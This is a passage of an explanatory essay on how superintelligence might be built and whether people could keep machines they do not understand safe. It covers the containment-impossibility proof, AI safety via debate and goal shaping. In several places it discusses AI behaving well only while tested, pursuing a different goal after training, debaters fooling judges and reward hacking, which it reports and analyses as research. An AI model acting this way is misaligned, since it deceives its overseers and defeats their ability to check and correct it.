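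The newest map covers the fly's brain and nerve cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) give its neuron count in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male*, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take more than 22 million years. Automation will greatly reduce that. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

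Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them, because the animal has to be alive. By late 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but they used simplified neurons and had no human wiring diagram to work from.

The most publicised attempt at a working copy of a brain is a virtual fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, linked to a simulated body with 87 joints. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Separate programs that learned to walk by imitating flies move the legs, rather than the brain model. The company's engineers picked a few neurons known to affect turning, speed, grooming and feeding, and chose by hand how strongly each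 should influence those programs. The model also has almost no learning, hunger or hormones.

A group led by Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington soon showed that the walking proves little. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. The worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six, and the skill must have come from the training. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

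The same doubt applies to a larger project at Stanford, which plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on five years of new data. Such a model could predict brain activity well and still be a simulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) also notes questions about the project's usefulness and feasibility.

### How a copied mind might stop being human

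If someone did copy a human brain accurately, the copy would be opaque in the way people are. Engineers could read every number in it without knowing why it liked jazz. As Hillis pointed out, a complete wiring diagram hasn't explained even how the worm behaves. In other respects the copy would be the least alien machine in this field, because it would speak a human language and use human concepts, and people could ask it what it thought.

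A copied brain wouldn't do exactly what the original would have done. Brains are noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow. But they still expect the copy to act in ways the original person might have.

Running the copy faster would separate it from people in another way. At a thousand times normal speed, it would wait almost 17 hours, by its own clock, for a reply that took a person one minute. A community of such copies would go through a thousand years of conversation and invention in one year of ordinary time. English speakers today can't read the English of a thousand years ago without lessons, and the copies' language and theories might drift as far from ours in that year. People could presumably learn to understand them through lessons, at least until another year added a further thousand years of change.

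Altering the copy could have deeper effects. Engineers might add neurons, enlarge its working memory or strengthen certain connections. Without a theory of how the brain produces thought, they would have to find improvements by trial and error, keeping the changes that raised the copy's test scores. De Garis proposed building minds by the same method, but here the search would start from a working mind. After hundreds of changes, the copy might have concepts that no ordinary brain can form. If engineers asked it whether it still thought like a person, its answer might be unreliable because the altered brain would be producing it.

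The idea of making a person more intelligent by editing an emulation of their brain is speculative. Nobody has emulated a mouse brain, let alone improved an emulated human one, and the first few hundred edits might just as easily produce confusion or madness as genius.

### A definition of the ideal agent

The third route starts with a definition. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it does on average across every task that a computer could set:

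Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, considered as a rule that chooses an action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a program can produce.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits.
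- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. An agent that scores 0.5 in a 10-bit environment adds 0.5/1,024 to its total. A perfect score in a 12-bit environment adds 1/4,096, half as much. The measure fits an informal idea of general intelligence, because an agent that plays brilliant chess but fails at everything else gets a low score. Critics object that people live in only one world, so an agent's performance across all possible worlds may not matter much to them.

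AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers all of them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it in two steps, which look like this with weights based on simplicity:

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν

next action = the a that makes Q(h, a) largest

Each ν is a possible environment, and ξ is the weighted mixture of them all. The history h is everything the agent has done and observed, and environments that predicted it badly lose weight. Q(h, a) is the total future reward that the mixture predicts if the agent takes action a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards.

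A machine with two buttons shows how this works. The red button always gives 1 point. The blue button either never gives points or always gives 5. Suppose the first possibility takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 8. Their weights are then 1/32 and 1/256, so the odds are 8 to 1 that blue never gives points. With one press left, red is worth 1 point and blue is worth 5/9 of a point on average, so AIXI presses red. With ten presses left, pressing red every time gives 10 points. Trying blue first gives a 1/9 chance of 50 points and an 8/9 chance of 9 points, since AIXI would switch to red after one wasted press. That averages about 13.6 points, so AIXI presses blue. No one has to program AIXI to be curious, because exploring raises its expected score when there is enough time left to use what it learns.

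The real calculation includes every computable world and extends many actions ahead. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes it as a single formula that alternates between averaging over what the environment might do and picking the best response.

### Understanding the definition but not the choices

A student can learn AIXI's full definition in an afternoon, but no computer can run it. Its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in every case. People therefore can't calculate what AIXI would do in any realistic situation. They know only that no other agent could expect more reward under the same weights. A complete explanation of any one of its choices would have to cover infinitely many worlds.

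AIXI is an extreme case of Vingean uncertainty and the clearest example of a design that people understand but whose behaviour they don't. Recognising a face is the opposite case, because people understand the behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it.

A bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever behaving optimally, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) therefore goes too far when it states that AIXI will eventually behave optimally in any environment to which it gives some weight. AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which depends slightly on the programming language. In a perverse language, the simplest world might be one where pressing any button but red permanently ends all reward. AIXI would then never press blue, so it would never find out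 that it was wrong. Adding deliberate exploration can fix this.

AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world, because it models only computable environments and any world that contains AIXI isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that can reason about themselves and others like them.

### From the ideal agent to a real one

Researchers have tried to build weaker versions that a computer could run. Hutter described one that considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a limited time. There are more than 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text. A computer that ran 10^18 steps a second would need more than 40,000 years to run one step of each.

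In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues got a version of AIXI to work by replacing the set of all programs with a much smaller family of prediction rules, and by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. Learning them all with one general method was a real achievement, though the games are small. Newer proposals remove other steps. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching exhaustively, and the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* predicts its future reward directly, without first modelling the world.

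Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build one. They also see a possible link with today's AI. Good prediction and good compression are equivalent, so a network that learns to predict very varied text may roughly approximate AIXI's mixture of worlds. Adding search and planning would supply the other half of AIXI. They call the argument incomplete, and modern AI didn't develop from this theory.

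If they are right, people would lose their understanding when an approximation replaces the ideal predictor. The ideal predictor is a weighted sum that anyone can write down, but the practical one is a neural network with trillions of weights. People can know what the network approximates without knowing how it does so or where the approximation fails. Veness's program was easier to understand because its prediction rules were explicit, but it was far less capable.

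### Methods that nobody has invented yet

Genewein and colleagues add another route, an "algorithmic paradigm shift", but concede that they can say little about it. Such a shift would be something like a completely new type of network or training procedure. Their examples include analog computing, chips that imitate the brain's pulses, and systems with an explicit model of the world. They don't count improvements that many researchers are already working on, such as better memory or learning after release. They expect researchers to look for a paradigm shift mainly if current methods stop improving.

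These approaches would differ widely in how well people could understand them. An explicit model of the world might be easier to inspect than today's networks if its parts corresponded to things people recognise. Analog hardware could be harder to inspect, because it might depend on the quirks of its components, as Thompson's tone detector did. Predictions about whether a future paradigm will be comprehensible are guesses, because the machines have not been designed yet.

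## Whether a machine that nobody understands can be kept safe

Most of the proposed routes to superintelligence would produce machines that work before people know why they work. Several writers conclude that such machines would be dangerous. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To keep a machine safe, people must understand it or be able to predict what it will do.
2. Nobody could understand or predict a superintelligence.
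3. So nobody could keep a superintelligence safe.

In his paper on controllability, Yampolskiy quotes a short version of the argument, that people would not understand superintelligences "because by definition, they are smarter than us", and so could not control them. This doesn't follow from the definition, since a machine can be smarter than people and still explain itself. His paper on unexplainability argues more practically that when a system fails, engineers need an accurate explanation to stop it from failing again. Yampolskiy adds that people used to accepting a machine's answers without explanations wouldn't notice if the answers became wrong or manipulative.

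Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was more concerned with conflicts of interest. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he expected people to understand such a machine about as well as pets understand their owners. If it had interests of its own, people could not "sort out the effect of any conflicts" between its interests and theirs. Suppose a machine running a power grid keeps more electricity in reserve than seems necessary. Engineers who could follow its reasoning could tell whether it was preparing for a cold winter or keeping the power for itself. Hibbard concludes that the machines must have no interests of their own, not that safety is impossible.

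A third version comes from the "Terrans", de Garis's name for people who would oppose building artilects. They argue that artilects will probably come from evolutionary engineering, so their behaviour will be too complex to predict and might therefore threaten humanity. This shows only that harm is possible, but the Terrans think that is reason enough not to build artilects when the survival of the species is at stake.

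### Whether safety requires understanding

People safely rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still don't fully understand how they work. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main effect in 1971. People use their phones every day even though, as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) points out, nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles.

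A good record can justify this trust without any theory. If a drug harms nobody in a trial of 3,000 people, statisticians can be 95% confident that it harms fewer than one person in 1,000. The calculation is valid only if later patients resemble those in the trial and the drug works the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

A machine that pursues goals might break both assumptions. If its goal were something people would refuse to allow, it would have a reason to behave well until testing ended. People would then see 3,000 good results whether the machine was safe or not. A superintelligence would also face situations that no test had covered, including some it had created. Its first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

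People also trust one another, although human brains are opaque and humans certainly have goals. A bank can employ a cashier without knowing how his brain works, because it knows roughly what people want, he can steal only so much, and the police can probably catch him. Nobody could take any of this for granted with a superintelligence.

The first premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version still holds. People need a good reason to expect that a machine won't do great harm. Past good behaviour is a weaker reason when the machine has goals, and knowing those goals would be a better one. Under Vingean uncertainty, a passenger can trust a driver whose turns she can't predict, as long as she knows where he wants to go.

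The argument also depends on what "safe" means. Yampolskiy accepts that people can build "safer" AI but not 100% safe AI, and says "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human existence is at stake. But if safety means no risk at all, even a machine that people fully understood would be unsafe, because it might break down or someone might misuse it. Partial safety is also very valuable, since reducing the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% in a world of 8 billion people would save 720 million lives on average. Yampolskiy's standard is more reasonable for a recurring risk, because a 1% risk every year compounds to about 63% over a century.

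### A proof about harmful programs

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. Their proof relies on Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program called Harm. Given any program and its input, Harm always says correctly whether running it would harm people.
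2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's result. So Harm can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, with inputs as complicated as the state of the world.

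The proof is valid but, like Rice's theorem, it rules out only a single procedure that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can see what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, just as people could carry out any program on paper but have reasons for choosing the ones they do.

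The theorem also allows for a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless, and rejects everything else. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as the assumptions behind its proofs were true. The theorem doesn't establish whether any useful superintelligence could pass such a check.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a machine nobody understands could be proved safe, because existing methods of proof work only for restricted kinds of program and input. Their example is the "busy beaver", a tiny machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 of the machines with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state machine and checked its work with a proof assistant. People can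 therefore find out whether particular machines stop without having a general method, but they needed decades to do it for machines whose full description fits on one line.

Another approach is to build safety in from the start. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that engineers can combine parts with proven properties into a system that has those properties too. In one design, a "judge function" examines every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output then satisfies the judge, however opaque the rest of the system is. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but one that recognised harmful plans would have to predict each plan's effects on the world, which is the very task people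 wanted the machine to help with.

### Checking results instead of reasons

Lean certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could fully explain it, and the check would have been just as reliable if the machine that wrote the proof had been trying to deceive people. Park wants to extend this kind of checking to AI reasoning with serious consequences by requiring systems to state the most important claims in a form that software can verify.

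Park also describes the weakness of this idea. A valid proof can start from false premises, serve the wrong objective or correctly answer a badly worded question. London's Millennium Bridge was strong enough to carry its crowds, but it swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000 because its designers had not allowed for how much people push sideways as they walk. A proof that the bridge could bear the crowd's weight would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the swaying. A superintelligence might see many such gaps in a specification that the people who wrote it had missed, and it could exploit them if its goals differed from theirs.

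Many results are also hard to check in time. The effects of a new economic policy or a change to human genes might not be clear for decades, and by then they could be hard to reverse.

### Letting machines argue

When people can't check an answer themselves, a second machine might show them what is wrong with it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

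Counting the primes below 10^20 shows how this might work. Suppose that one debater, Alice, states a false total:

1. Alice must say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to her total.
2. Since the total is false, at least one of the two numbers is false as well. The other debater, Bob, points to a false one.
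3. Alice must divide that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a part with a false count.
4. After 67 halvings, only one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime and finds that Alice was wrong.

The judge does 67 additions and tests one number. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with ideas from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need. They represent the judge as a program, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single expert supplies an answer for the judge to check, the judge can handle a class called NP, which includes finding the factors of a number. In a debate with perfect players, the correct answer to question q is "yes"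 exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer x₂, and so on, until the judge accepts her case. Debates of this kind can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

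The theorem assumes perfect players. Bob can find the false count only if he knows how many primes are in each part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original method could require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed new forms of debate in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Another problem is the "obfuscated argument". According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers found that a dishonest debater could construct a long, complicated argument to which the honest one had no short reply. If an argument has a thousand plausible steps, an honest debater might be sure the conclusion is false but not know which step to attack.

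The judge must also be able to follow the step that decides the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine two machines arguing about a proof in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, before a judge who has never studied it. The judge can still see that a conclusion follows from agreed premises without knowing what a "forgetful functor" is. This works when people can use a concept mechanically, but Irving and colleagues concede that much human reasoning uses concepts in ways nobody can formalise. Debate therefore deals better with explanations that are too long than with cognitive closure.

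Experiments with human judges have given debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for a series of experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one.

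The people who read debates ended up only a little more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. They had started below 50%, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Groups whose members voted, with some votes counting more than others, reached 65.3%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall might have been due to chance.

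Carro and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, in which debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training models by debate made them less likely to exploit flaws in how an AI judge scored them. In another experiment, however, the debaters learned to fool the judge.

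The trend for stronger systems is more worrying. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversaw a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, the weaker system succeeded most often at debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. Yampolskiy is surprised that anyone would propose targeting people with competing explanations from AIs, which could tailor their arguments to each person's weaknesses. The opposing debater would have a reason to expose such tricks, but a judge already fooled by them might not listen.

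### Shaping what the machine wants

People would have much less need to follow a machine's reasoning if they knew that its only goal was to benefit them. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, see humanity's main advantage as the fact that designers decide a machine's goals. A machine that only tried to help people achieve their own goals would not be a threat, however intelligent it became.

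Hibbard's remedy for conflicts of interest was to design machines that love all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. Critics objected that such a machine might fill the world with smiling dolls. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) replied that a superintelligence would recognise human happiness better than people do. It probably would, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a machine could recognise that dolls aren't happy and still make them if its reward counted smiles.

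Hibbard found some of the other difficulties himself. He saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He later proposed that machines should help the least happy people first, but then noticed that a few people whom nothing could cheer up might take all the machines' attention.

The machine also has to interpret what people ask for. In one of Yampolskiy's examples, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. A car that works out what she wants takes her to the nearest toilet, and one that decides what is best for her might drive her to the gym. As the car decides more for itself, a badly worded order can do less harm, but the passenger has less control.

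Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it were willing to follow them. By analogy, ants that could talk to people might ask for more sugar, but they would have nothing useful to say about a choice between two drainage plans, even if one would flood their nest.

Opacity is a further problem because engineers can't simply read a neural network's goals from its weights. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, and Melo and colleagues describe how a model might pursue the intended goal in training and a different one afterwards. To shape a machine's goals, people would therefore still need to know what it is trying to do, though this takes much less understanding than following all its thoughts. Interpretability research might one day reveal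 those goals.

### Whether to build such machines

De Garis expects the dispute between the Terrans and their opponents, the "Cosmists", to dominate this century's politics. Cosmists want to build artilects. They consider human concerns trivial in a universe billions of years old, and for them creating godlike minds would be something like a religion. Their case doesn't depend on understanding what they build, and awe is part of the attraction. They also predict that human curiosity, economic growth and military rivalry will make artilects impossible to stop, but even if that is true, it doesn't show that people should build them.

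Terrans would reject artilects because nobody could be sure what the machines would do. De Garis predicts that some Terrans would kill to prevent artilects from being built. A third group, the "Cyborgs", would add artificial parts to their own brains to avoid being left behind. When de Garis asked his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects, between 40% and 60% said yes, though people who attend such talks may not be typical.

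Hibbard looked for a middle way between a ban and no regulation. He thought voters would not give up the prospect of wealth without work, but would support laws on what goals the machines may have, much as they support safety rules for cars. To enforce such laws, inspectors would have to find out what a machine's goals are, which they can't yet do reliably.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody understands a system well enough to choose exactly what goals it will end up with. They expect a superintelligence built this way to pursue goals that would lead to human extinction, and they want an international agreement to stop its development. Their prediction is about machines built with anything like today's methods and knowledge, so unlike Yampolskiy they don't treat this lack of understanding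 as permanent. The most disputed part of their argument is the step from imprecise goals to deadly ones. Training might produce goals that are imperfect but good enough, and nobody can currently look inside a model to find out.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, wants to build a "humanist superintelligence". In a November 2025 essay, he asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and proposed AI that stays within limits, serves people and mostly works on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. Doctors can compare a diagnosis with what later happens to the patient, even if they can't understand how the machine reached it. But a system that excelled only at medicine would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, so the proposal avoids part of the problem by making the machine less general.

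Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the debate proposal, opposes a general pause but wants governments to slow the most advanced work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and power for governments to block dangerous training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a delay would help only if people could understand the new model given more time. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

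In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Officials enforcing a ban would have to recognise a superintelligence, though nobody would have to establish whether it could be understood. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent, just as none can decide whether it is harmful. Here too, officials would need to judge only particular systems, and they could test what those systems can do.

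In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement. Officials could enforce this ban without understanding the machines, but machines already do some AI research, so officials would have to decide how much to allow.
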